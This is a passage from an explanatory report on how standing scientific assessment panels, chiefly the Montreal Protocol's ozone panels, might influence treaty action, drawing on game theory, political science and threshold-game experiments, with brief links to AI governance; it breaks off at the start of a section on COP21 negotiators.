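# Standing Scientific Assessment Panels and Treaty Action, from the Ozone Layer to AI

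## What assessment panels are and how they could move a treaty

A standing scientific assessment panel is a group of experts who review the research on a problem every few years and report to the governments that can act on it. The review, called an assessment, is a structured reading of existing studies meant to inform decisions, and the experts do not normally run new studies for it. The panel is "standing" because it has a lasting mandate to update its assessments, unlike a commission that reports once and dissolves. The most famous such panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UN General Assembly created another, for artificial intelligence, in August 2025.

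The panels that serve the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, are tied unusually directly to binding rules. They report to the same governments that can change the treaty's limits, and those governments must review the limits on a fixed schedule, after receiving the panels' reports. People who want international rules for advanced AI often cite the Protocol as a model because it has done well. It is less clear whether the panels caused governments to act or whether governments would have acted anyway, and the case for copying the panels depends on the answer.

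### The ozone treaty and its review rule

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's short-wave ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages plants. The Montreal Protocol limits how much its parties, the states that have joined, may produce and consume of the chemicals that destroy that ozone. The first limits covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans, and halons, which put out fires. The Protocol is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. The parties make decisions at a yearly Meeting of the Parties.

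A treaty rule that limits something is a control measure. The Protocol's control measures count weighted tonnes. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, which is its destructive power per tonne relative to a reference gas, CFC-11. A party's "calculated" production of a group of chemicals is then

calculated production = sum over chemicals of (tonnes produced in the year × ozone-depleting potential)

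and its consumption is production plus imports minus exports, in the same units. Halon 1301 has a potential of 10, so a tonne of it uses up as much of the allowance as ten tonnes of CFC-11. The weights are scientific estimates, which means that some expert judgment sits inside the legal limit before any panel reports.

*Article 6*, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, requires the parties to assess the control measures in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, the parties must convene panels of experts, who then have a year to report. The article requires only the review, so the parties may then leave every limit unchanged.

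In May 1989 the parties set up four panels, and in 1990 they merged two of them. The three that remain divide the work as follows, according to the Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, a guide for new delegates:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the related atmospheric science, including the links between ozone and climate.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what ozone loss does to human health and the environment.
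- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers substitutes, alternative technologies, emissions and possible replacements for exempted uses. It also estimates how much money developing countries need in order to comply.

TEAP has five technical options committees under it, each for a group of industries, such as refrigeration or foams.

A full assessment cycle is slow, and the one for the 2026 reports will take about four years. The parties chose its areas of focus in October 2023. The timetable from NOAA, the US agency that hosts the science assessment's website, shows author teams forming in early 2025, two rounds of external review, and a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 to settle the executive summary. The full science report is due at the end of 2026, and the parties will take it up in 2027. Some answers come sooner. At the same 2023 meeting, the parties also asked about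 emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that escapes as a by-product of chemical manufacture, and the Secretariat's *Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP)* page lists the panel's answer under September 2024. The panels also send the parties yearly progress reports.

The panels cost little to run. Members are unpaid, and the Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026) reports that bringing experts from developing countries to panel meetings cost between about 161,000 and 316,000 US dollars a year from 2022 to 2025. The same note reports that nine of TEAP's 19 members come from developing countries, compared with six of the 66 people at the Scientific Assessment Panel's review meeting.

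### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can change the Protocol in two ways, and the panels' reports feed into both.

An adjustment changes the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls. It can bring a deadline forward, deepen a cut or correct an ozone-depleting potential. Under the Secretariat's *Article 2*, the parties decide on adjustments "based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6", and proposals must be sent to them at least six months before the meeting. The parties must try for consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting (those to which Article 5 gives easier terms) and a majority of the others voting. If 150 parties vote, 110 of them developing countries, the adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from the developing countries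 and 21 from the other 40. Twenty of those 40 could therefore block a change that the remaining 130 parties all support. An earlier wording, which the Secretariat also publishes, instead required the two-thirds to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the heaviest users could block an adjustment if they acted together.

Once adopted, an adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no state has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary circulates the decision. In Copenhagen in 1992, for example, the parties adjusted the limits on production and consumption of chemicals on two of the treaty's lists. The third edition of the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes these changes as binding on all parties, and they took effect the following September.

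An amendment changes the treaty itself, usually to add new chemicals. *Article 9* of the Vienna Convention, the 1985 framework agreement under which the Protocol was adopted, sets the procedure. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the Protocol's parties present and voting can adopt an amendment. Each state then decides whether to ratify it. Unless the Protocol provides otherwise, the amendment enters into force ninety days after two-thirds of the parties have accepted it, and only among those that have.

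The latest example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016. It added limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry had adopted to replace ozone-depleting chemicals and which turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. It also gave the parties a new power to adjust the global warming potentials used to weight these gases (official text, UK government, 2024). Almost all countries have ratified the amendment, but Iran has not, so the HFC limits do not bind it. At the November 2026 Meeting of the Parties, the head of Iran's ozone unit blamed the delay on US and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38*.

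If a panel's report shows that a listed chemical needs faster cuts, a new limit can bind the whole world little more than a year later. If the chemical is not on the list, controlling it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In *Decision II/16*, from 1990, the parties recommended a review of Article 9 to speed up amendments, but the ratification requirement remains.

### Who controls the text

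A panel can run in two ways, and they differ in who has the last word on the summary that ministers read.

Experts control the wording of the ozone panels' reports. The UN Environment Programme's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology and Economic Assessment Panels* (1999), written by panel members, describes Article 6 as separating assessment from political decision-making. The Scientific Assessment Panel's authors send their drafts to outside reviewers, then meet with reviewers for a week to agree on the chapter conclusions and finish the executive summary. Government delegates do not vote on the wording. TEAP's members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from governments or companies. They report by consensus, must include minority views, and may not recommend policy. In 1989 the parties asked a working group of governments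 to turn the first panel reports into recommendations.

The panels are still not independent of governments. The parties choose the questions, decide what to do with the answers and, in TEAP's case, nominate and appoint the members. Many of the experts also work for governments. Of the four co-chairs named in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), one works at NOAA and another at NASA. But governments cannot remove sentences they dislike from the panels' reports.

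Government delegates to the IPCC go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists who drafted it, and each sentence needs the delegates' agreement. The scientists check that each sentence still matches the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing. Delegates have fought at length over wording in these sessions. Supporters of the procedure argue that a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in a negotiation a year later. Critics say that delegates can delay or soften findings that hurt them, and that readers who know this may trust the summary less. A report that experts control avoids this bargaining, but governments can more easily ignore it because they never agreed to it.

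### Five links from a report to a rule

A panel's work could move a treaty in at least five ways. The ozone case has an example of each, though not every example comes from a panel.

- Raising the issue: by 1985, according to UNEP, assessments were already predicting substantial ozone losses if CFC emissions kept growing, although nobody could yet separate any CFC damage from natural variation.
- Setting a target: the 2022 assessment put the ozone layer's return to its 1980 state at around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, as WMO reports, and governments can judge a proposed rule by how far it moves those dates.
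- Showing workable options: the Secretariat's *Annex VI*, the panels' original terms of reference, told the technical panel to explore every option for phasing out the controlled chemicals, from refrigeration to halons.
- Prompting revision: the Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent escapes, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, give the parties a reason to reopen that exemption.
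- Detecting violations: measurements of the air show a different level of HFC-23 emissions from the one that countries' reports imply.

Raising an issue, setting a target and showing options can happen before any treaty exists. Revision and detection need limits already in force, so they matter most to a panel that serves an existing agreement.

Detection is also where the experts' authority is most limited. A mismatch between atmospheric measurements and reported emissions does not identify the factory responsible or prove that any party broke a rule. According to the Secretariat, the parties responded to the HFC-23 gap at their November 2026 meeting by encouraging countries to share emissions data voluntarily and asking the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

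### The problem of proof

If a panel reports that a chemical is dangerous and governments ban it two years later, the report may have persuaded them. Or a frightening discovery may have reached the newspapers, and public alarm may have pushed governments both to commission the report and to impose a ban that would have come without it. The order of events is the same in both cases. UNEP's own account of the decisions of 1985 and 1987 lists legal, social, ethical and political considerations that governments weighed alongside the science.

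The design of the ozone treaty makes it harder to tell whether panel reports cause treaty decisions. The panels report at least every four years and the parties meet every year, so nearly every decision comes within four years of a report, whatever its cause. The parties must also base adjustments on the Article 6 assessments, so an adjustment that cites the panels may reflect this legal requirement more than their influence.

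Causation can also run from the governments to the report. When the parties told the technical panel in 1989 to look for ways of phasing out the controlled chemicals, they were already considering a phase-out. If the panel then found one feasible and the parties adopted it, some of their will to act came before its report. States may also be more willing to set up a good panel when they already intend to cooperate, in which case successful treaties would tend to have good panels even if the panels had no effect. Testimony from participants helps only a little, because they may be inclined to credit the panels. The 1999 synthesis set out to show how the parties had used the panels' reports, and its editorial team had good reason to think the reports mattered.

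Better evidence that a panel influenced a treaty would be a decision that uses a detail only the panel could have supplied, such as a date or a quantity, or a government that changes its position after a report while public opinion at home stays the same. Cases in which a panel gave clear advice and governments did nothing are also useful, because they show how much a report can achieve without political will.

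| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The conditions under which better knowledge would change what a state agrees to | Whether real governments meet those conditions |
| Controlled experiments | Whether people cooperate more when only the information changes | Whether states under domestic pressure behave like volunteers playing for small sums |
| Case histories | Who changed position, when, and for what stated reasons | What would have happened without the panel |
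| Comparisons across treaties | Whether certain kinds of panel tend to go with stronger action | Which came first, the good panel or the will to act |
| The first AI assessments | How such bodies form, whom they include and how fast they report | Any effect on treaty limits, since no treaty yet caps AI development |
| Arguments by analogy | Which features of older panels an AI panel might copy | Whether AI resembles the older problems where it matters |

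## Theory: when shared science changes what states will agree to

A state that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost of the cut, while the benefit spreads to everyone who shares the air or water. If ten similar states share a sea, each gets about a tenth of the benefit of its own cut. Each is best off when the other nine cut and it does not, and since all ten can work this out, they cut very little. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. No authority above the states can force them to cut pollution, so a treaty lasts only if every member would rather stay in than leave. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing.

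Better knowledge does not obviously help governments reach a treaty, because they can agree on every fact about a pollutant and each still prefer that the others cut emissions. A panel can change what governments will sign only if its findings change what they gain by joining or what they believe their interests to be. Economists have mostly studied the gains, while political scientists have mostly studied the beliefs.

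### A threshold, known and unknown

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, modelled a disaster that strikes if the world's total emissions cuts fall short of some threshold. He found that whether countries know where the threshold lies changes the whole problem. The following numbers are from a simplified version of his model.

Ten states will each lose 15 in a disaster if their total cuts fall short of a threshold. Each unit of cuts costs 1 to the state that makes it. Suppose first that everyone knows the threshold is 100. If each state cuts 10 units, they avoid the disaster. A state that then stopped cutting would save 10 but lose 15, because the total would fall to 90. No state can gain by free-riding on the others, so the dilemma disappears.

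Paying nothing is also stable, because if nobody else pays, a single state would have to spend 100 to save itself 15. The states therefore face a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and all of them prefer the one in which everyone pays. A treaty is a good way to settle on it. Barrett also showed why nobody would leave such a treaty, if its members can commit themselves before outsiders act. If one of the ten leaves, the other nine can lower their own cuts to a total of a little over 85 and let the outsider supply the rest. The outsider will do so, because missing the threshold would cost it 15, and it ends up paying almost 15 instead of the 10 it would have paid as a member.

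Now suppose that the threshold could lie anywhere between 60 and 140, with equal chance. Each unit of cuts inside that range lowers the probability of disaster by 1/80. To the state that pays for it, the unit is worth

value of a unit = loss from disaster ÷ width of the range = 15/80 = 0.19

and it costs 1. No state pays, whatever the others do. Yet the unit is worth 1.9 to the ten states together, and if each paid 14 the total would reach 140 and remove the risk entirely. Each would spend 14 to avoid a loss of 15. All would gain, and the prisoners' dilemma is back.

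If scientists can narrow the range to between 95 and 105, a unit is worth 15/10, or 1.5, to the state that pays for it. That is more than it costs, so a deal in which each state pays 10.5 is stable again. The break-even width of the range is 15, where a unit is worth exactly its cost of 1.

| Where the threshold may lie | Width of range | Value of a unit to the state that pays | Value of a unit to all ten | Outcome |
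|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 | 10 | 1.50 | 15.0 | A treaty can hold at 10.5 each |
| 92.5 to 107.5 | 15 | 1.00 | 10.0 | Break-even |
| 80 to 120 | 40 | 0.38 | 3.8 | Nobody pays, though 12 each would leave all better off |
| 60 to 140 | 80 | 0.19 | 1.9 | Nobody pays, though 14 each would leave all better off |
| 45 to 155 | 110 | 0.14 | 1.4 | Removing the risk would cost 15.5 each, more than the loss |

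Uncertainty about the size of the disaster hinders collective action much less than uncertainty about the threshold. If the threshold is known to be 100 but the loss is equally likely to be 5 or 25, a state that goes by averages expects to lose 15 and still pays 10. Barrett concluded that uncertainty about where the threshold lies is what matters for collective action. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found the same contrast in the laboratory.

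In Barrett's own model, the cost of cuts rises steeply as a country makes more of them, and cuts also slow gradual harm. His example has twenty countries and a disaster threshold of 600. If the countries know the threshold, avoiding disaster is worth the collective cost when each stands to lose at least 50, and they will make the necessary cuts without further enforcement when each stands to lose at least 421. If they know only that the threshold lies between 590 and 610, his table puts the second figure at 8,703, which would mean that even slight uncertainty makes cooperation without further enforcement extremely difficult.

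That entry looks too high. To cover the whole range, each of the twenty countries must cut 30.5 units, and the last unit costs it 30.5. That unit gains the country 1 by slowing the gradual harm and, because the range is 20 wide, a twentieth of its loss from disaster. The country therefore breaks even on the last unit when that loss is 590, and the paper's own formula for a country's best choice gives the same answer. The table seems to multiply by the number of countries one time too many. For a range of 500 to 700, the formula gives a loss of 6,800, while a loss of 113 would justify the cuts collectively, so wide uncertainty is still ruinous. But a panel that located the threshold to within a couple of percent would restore most of what certainty provides, which is a more hopeful result for panels than the paper's.

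The model overstates the value of panels in other ways. It assumes that countries are identical and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within a fixed range, an assumption Barrett notes is unusually favorable to coordination. If the probability instead tails off gradually, the last units of cuts reduce the risk too little for any country to make them. Many harms also grow steadily with each tonne, with no threshold for a panel to find. Barrett advised negotiators to look for strategies that work without a known threshold, such as the ozone treaty's limits on trade with non-members, which made joining worthwhile once enough other countries had joined.

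### What happens if some states do not believe the panel

The example assumes that all ten states accept the same range. Suppose the panel reports 95 to 105, but two governments distrust it, still believe 60 to 140, and pay nothing. The other eight can still reach 105 by paying 13.1 each, which is less than the 15 they would each lose. With three doubters, the remaining seven would have to pay exactly 15 each and would gain nothing. With four, the remaining six would have to pay 17.5 each, more than they would lose, so they would not agree to the deal.

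So on these numbers, a panel has to convince eight in ten states, not all of them. It also matters which states doubt the science. If ten states are equal, eight can cooperate without the other two, but if one doubter produces half of the pollution, the rest probably cannot.

A government also has a reason to fake doubt. If it expects the other nine to cover the cost, it can save 10 by claiming not to believe the panel. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether its doubts are sincere or an excuse for free riding. The excuse is harder to use if the panel includes experts from that state, though the model does not show how many would be needed.

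### When learning makes agreement harder

More knowledge can only help in the threshold example, but it can do harm in other models because the states learn different things.

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, considered three countries that know how much the world will gain from cutting pollution but not how the gain will divide among them. If they negotiate before finding out, they all have the same expectations and all three join. If they negotiate afterwards, the country that learns it will gain little stays out, and at most two sign. Na and Shin concluded that better scientific information may have negative social value.

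In the example of the ten states, suppose the threshold is 100, and the disaster would cost five of the states 25 each and the other five only 5 each. While nobody knows which states are which, each expects to lose 15 and agrees to pay 10. Once a panel publishes the list, the five with little at stake will not pay 10 to avoid a loss of 5, so the equal split fails. A deal is still possible, since the exposed states could pay 16 each and the others 4, but they would have to negotiate it, and each state would now know exactly what it could hold out for.

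Oran Young, a political scientist who studies how international regimes form, had made a similar argument without using algebra. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, proposed a model of "institutional bargaining" that borrows the idea of a veil of uncertainty from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. States negotiating a rule meant to last for decades cannot be sure how it will affect them, so each has some reason to prefer a rule that is fair to whoever ends up badly placed. Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) distinguishes this from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people do not even know who they are in society. A panel that forecasts a rule's consequences for each country removes the uncertainty, and negotiating positions harden.

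The economist Richard Cooper argued the reverse in 1989, from the history of public health. Governments held conferences on cholera and quarantine from the middle of the nineteenth century, and on his account they could not agree on common rules until they agreed on how the disease spread. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of doubt. Governments compromise more readily when they don't know who will bear the cost of a rule, but doubt about how a disease spreads leaves them unsure whether the rule would work at all, which helps no one negotiate.

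*Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) presents a model in which learning does harm even when every country is affected alike. Each country either pollutes or does not. Polluting earns a country 1 and harms every country, itself included, by an amount *g*. Treaty members act together, so they stop polluting only if the number of members times *g* exceeds 1, because the harm they do to one another then outweighs what they earn. The only stable treaty has just enough members to meet this condition. If it had one more, any member could leave and the rest would still not pollute, so somebody would leave.

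Worse pollution therefore leads to a smaller treaty, since a treaty needs five members at *g* = 0.22 and only two at *g* = 0.6. For ten countries that think these two values equally likely, the formulas of Kolstad and Ulph give the following results, on a scale where no treaty scores −31 and all ten countries stopping pollution scores 0.

| When the countries learn the true value of *g* | Treaty members | Expected total payoff |
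|---|---|---|
| After all decisions | 3 | −21.7 |
| Before deciding whether to join | 5 if *g* is low, 2 if it is high | −23.0 |
| After joining, before deciding whether to pollute | 2 | −26.0 |

Learning before joining raises average membership from 3 to 3.5 but leaves the world worse off, because the treaty is smallest when pollution does the most harm. The ten governments can lose by learning because each knows that the others will react to the news, so none can ignore it. A single decision-maker could never lose this way, since it could ignore what it learned.

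This result is partly an artifact of the model's set-up. Countries can only pollute or not pollute, so a better estimate of the damage can do harm but can never help them decide how much to cut. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Finus and Pintassilgo let countries choose how much to cut, and the result reverses when all of them are uncertain about the same overall level of benefit. Three countries sign whether or not they have learned that level, but they do better when they have learned it because they avoid cutting too much or too little.

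Finus and Pintassilgo then returned to the case of Na and Shin, where the uncertainty is about who gains. With more than three countries, three sign if they have not learned who gains and two sign if they have, so learning still makes the treaty smaller. But if members can make suitable transfers to one another and there are ten or more countries, learning leads to larger treaties and a higher total payoff than not learning. Once countries know who gains most, those that do can pay for cuts where cuts are cheapest.

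In other studies, the timing of knowledge matters less or has a different effect. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* extended the three-country model to any number of countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after the science came in. *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty* (Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel, 2014) found that uncertainty may even raise participation when the countries' own pollution drives the risk. Models this sensitive to their assumptions cannot settle whether panels help. In these models, though, the information most likely to hurt cooperation is a breakdown of winners and losers given to governments that cannot compensate one another.

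### Experts, brokers and interests

All of these models assume that a government knows what it wants. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas argued that on technical questions it often does not, and that experts help it decide. His account centres on epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to see adopted. Physicists who agree about the science of the ozone layer but have no common view of what to do about it would not qualify.

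When officials do not understand a problem and cannot tell which policy would serve their country, they ask experts, whose description of the problem makes some options look sensible and others reckless. Members of the network then take jobs in ministries and international agencies, and their view becomes the official one. Because their colleagues in other countries do the same, governments enter negotiations with similar ideas of their own interests. Haas developed this account from the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where the governments that became the strongest supporters of pollution controls were those in which marine scientists and ecologists had gained a foothold. He later applied it to the ozone treaty.

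A standing panel seems well suited to producing an epistemic community, because it brings the same people together for years and many of them work for their governments. But a panel forbidden to recommend policy, as the ozone treaty's technology panel is, lacks the fourth element of Haas's definition, a common policy enterprise, at least on paper.

Karen Litfin objected in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that this account separates knowledge from interests too sharply, as though scientists produced facts and politicians then received them. Facts reach a negotiation already framed, because somebody has chosen which findings to put first, which baseline to measure from and which uncertainty to stress. She called the people who do this knowledge brokers, and they are often officials or activists rather than researchers. Which framings they can get accepted depends on the interests and mood of the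 moment.

The range of 60 to 140 gives a broker a lot of room in presenting the science. Delegates who all accept the panel's numbers can truthfully report that cuts of 60 might be enough, that only 140 is safe, or that the science is too uncertain to act on. On Litfin's view, a consensus among scientists therefore does not by itself point to any policy, and a new framing can alter governments' positions even when the evidence has hardly changed.

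Her criticism is strongest against the idea that experts persuade governments by the weight of evidence. It is weaker against Haas's point about jobs, because a scientist inside a ministry is well placed to do the framing. Young took a position between the two in *Political leadership and regime formation*, accepting that interested parties try to control ideas but holding that ideas can also act as an independent force.

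Radoslav Dimitrov asked what states need to know about a problem before they will agree to act. His *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003) distinguishes information about a problem's extent, its causes, and its consequences across borders, and compares ozone depletion with deforestation. Governments knew a good deal about how fast forests were disappearing and why, but had much less reliable evidence that one country's deforestation harms another. Repeated negotiations failed to produce a binding global forest treaty. With ozone, governments had reliable evidence of harm to everyone even while the extent of the loss was still in doubt.

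This fits the bargaining problem well. A state has a reason to make concessions in return for another state's restraint only if the other's behaviour hurts it, so measuring a purely domestic loss more precisely gives other states no such reason. Two cases are weak support for a general rule, though, and they differ in much besides the evidence. Forests are valuable national property with millions of people living off them, while CFCs were industrial products that a few companies made. Dimitrov's distinction is still useful for judging any panel's report, since a panel can easily spend most of its effort measuring how large a problem has become.

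### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

A finding of the right kind can still fail if governments do not accept the body that reports it. David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) and in later work on environmental assessments that users judge an assessment on its salience, credibility and legitimacy. An assessment is salient if it bears on a decision users face, credible if they find its evidence and arguments scientifically sound, and legitimate if they think the process was fair to them and respected their values and interests. An assessment that falls badly short on any one of these is unlikely to have influence, however well it does on the other two.

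All three depend on the audience's judgment, so a report can have them in one country and lack them in another. Indian officials may find a study written entirely by American and European scientists credible and still see it as other countries' argument for limiting India's growth.

Measures that raise one of these qualities often lower another. Scientists who work in isolation from governments protect their credibility, but they may answer questions governments aren't asking, and governments that had no part in the work may distrust it. Involving officials improves relevance and fairness but makes the science look negotiated. The climate panel's line-by-line approval is an example of this tradeoff. Finishing a report in time for a meeting makes it more salient but leaves less time to check it.

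Improving one quality does not always mean an equal loss in another. Cash and colleagues found that some organisations raised all three at once by working between experts and users, keeping them in regular contact, translating between their vocabularies and mediating openly when they disagreed. The framework is hard to test because, when governments ignore a report, an analyst can nearly always find afterwards that it lacked one of the three qualities. The framework is therefore informative only if somebody rates the qualities before the outcome is known.

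### What each theory predicts about panels

If Barrett is right, a panel's influence should come in jumps. In the worked example, narrowing the range from 80 to 40 and then to 20 would produce no cuts, but narrowing it to 14 would make full cuts possible. Better estimates of the disaster's severity should change little, and a panel studying a harm with no sharp threshold should have little effect by this route.

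The learning models imply that governments should find it easier to sign before a panel reports losses country by country, unless the treaty can pay those that gain least. The ozone treaty provides money for developing countries, so its success would not contradict Na and Shin. An agreement without a fund would be a harder test of their model.

Haas's account predicts that governments employing members of the expert network will move first, and that others will follow once such people gain influence at home, even if their industries' stakes have not changed. Litfin's predicts that governments on opposite sides will cite the same report, and that some important shifts will happen without a new finding. Cases where a government reverses its position soon after a report can distinguish the two accounts. Such a reversal is good evidence for Haas if only the officials' beliefs had changed, but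 poor evidence if the country's main companies had just found a profitable substitute.

In Dimitrov's view, whether a report leads to a treaty depends on its content. A panel could document a growing problem for decades without a treaty following if it did not reliably show that the harm crosses borders. Cash and colleagues would expect governments to respond differently to the same report, depending on who helped produce it. Their view implies that developing countries would trust the ozone technology panel, where they fill nearly half the seats, more readily than the science panel, whose review meeting included few of their experts.

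## Controlled experiments: does clearer science produce more cooperation?

Experimenters can give similar groups the same problem with different information and compare what they do. Economists have done this with games based on Barrett's threshold model. Psychologists have studied an earlier step, whether readers take in what a panel reports.

### Threshold games with students

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and another €20 to cover possible losses. A student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten members, but if the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. The chips stood for emissions cuts, though the instructions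 did not mention climate change.

Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw these figures, but nobody had to honour them. The students practised five times with changing partners and then played once for money. If the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a spinning wheel on their screens determined its value at the end.

When the group knew that it needed 150 chips, it could reach that threshold if each student bought 15. Each would then finish with €12.50 on top of the €20. If nobody bought any chips, each would lose €4 of the €20. In another version, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Buying all 200 chips would still have left each student €14 better off than buying none. But once the group had bought 100, an extra €1 chip was worth only €0.20 to its buyer, €0.05 from the payout and €0.15 from the lower risk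 of losing €15.

Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the size of the loss avoided the loss, as did all ten groups that knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold avoided it, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. Four of these groups bought enough chips to have some chance of avoiding it, at best one in five, but all four lost when the wheel was spun.

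Barrett's theory predicts that cooperation in this game will return when the range is narrower than 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 300 more students and three narrower ranges. The table combines the two studies, with ten groups in each row.

| Threshold | Chips needed to be safe | Average bought by a group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
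|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150, size of loss uncertain | 150 | 156 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100 to 200, size of loss uncertain | 200 | 80 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Cooperation broke down between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicted. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that fell short of 155 still bought enough for a 30 to 80 percent chance of escaping the loss. With 140 to 160, the highest group total was 139, just below the range. With only ten groups per row, the drop from eight safe groups to four could be chance, but the collapse at 140 to 160 is much too large for that.

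The theory predicts that contributions fall to zero once the range is too wide, but the students' contributions declined gradually. Facing a range of 100 to 200, 30 percent of students bought nothing and 36 percent bought only the ten cheap chips. Better science could therefore increase effort for years without preventing the disaster, and governments might respond to a vague warning by doing what is cheap.

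Promises also became less reliable. Students facing the widest range pledged slightly more on average than those who knew the threshold, 15.8 chips against 14.7, and then bought half as many. In their questionnaires, many said they had used proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute. If governments behave similarly, ambitious promises after a panel's report are weak evidence of its influence, and actual cuts are much better evidence.

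Even when a group knew the threshold, one unreliable member could make it fail. In both groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, one student bought far fewer chips than pledged. Everyone bought at the same time, so nobody could make up the difference.

### Warnings that arrive partway through

Governments act between a standing panel's reports, so a game played once misses much of what a panel does. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* used a game with ten rounds. The 240 participants, from the University of Western Australia, played in groups of six. Each started with 40 dollars and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 dollars per round. If the group's total missed the threshold, each member lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

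Some groups knew that the threshold was 120 dollars, and the rest knew only that it lay between 0 and 240. After five rounds, a third of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that the threshold lay between 84 and 156, and another third received one that it lay between 108 and 132. Groups that knew the threshold contributed 119 dollars on average, and uncertain groups that got no warning contributed 101. The vaguer warning raised this to 109, a difference that chance could explain, while the more precise one raised it to 124. The precise warning also made groups more likely to avoid the loss, though the researchers describe that improvement as unreliable.

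The precise warning and Magdeburg's range of 135 to 165 both placed the threshold within 10 percent either side of its midpoint, yet every group in Magdeburg failed. The rules probably explain the difference. In the Australian game, a player who held back a dollar kept only ten cents of it if the group failed, so contributing cost little when failure looked likely. In Magdeburg the loss was a fixed €15, and a student who saved a euro kept all of it whether or not the group failed. The precision a panel needs therefore depends on what each state would lose in the disaster and what it would save by doing nothing, so a panel cannot aim for a standard margin of error.

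Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, then tested warnings that also raised the midpoint of the threshold range. They recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups in each condition. Each player had 40 tokens. The groups that would receive a warning started with a threshold range of 50 to 150 tokens. Halfway through, some learned that the threshold was between 135 and 165, and others that it was between 145 and 155.

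The warnings had a clear effect on contributions, but few groups reached 150 tokens. Only 28 percent of groups with the less precise warning and 36 percent of those with the more precise one did so, compared with 28 percent of groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the beginning. Groups fell short partly because they had little time left. In the researchers' model, a group contributes about 60 tokens in the first five rounds. It could then add at most 100 more, so reaching 150 required nearly the maximum contribution in every remaining round.

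Some groups in this experiment knew the threshold from the start, and their results qualify the more hopeful findings from Magdeburg. All 25 groups that needed 100 tokens reached the threshold, but only 64 percent did when they needed 150, which was three quarters of everything a group held. Even a panel that located a danger exactly might not prompt enough action if avoiding the danger were expensive.

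The warnings did help groups reach a smaller goal of 100 tokens. Every group that received the more precise warning reached it, compared with 80 percent of groups that received no warning, although this difference was only borderline statistically significant. Learning that the danger was closer than expected may have led groups to do more than they had first planned, even though they did less than they now needed to.

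### How negotiators at the Paris conference read a forecast

Students playing these games accepted the range they were given, but diplomats may not accept a panel's numbers. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they do, through interviews with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their country's delegation.

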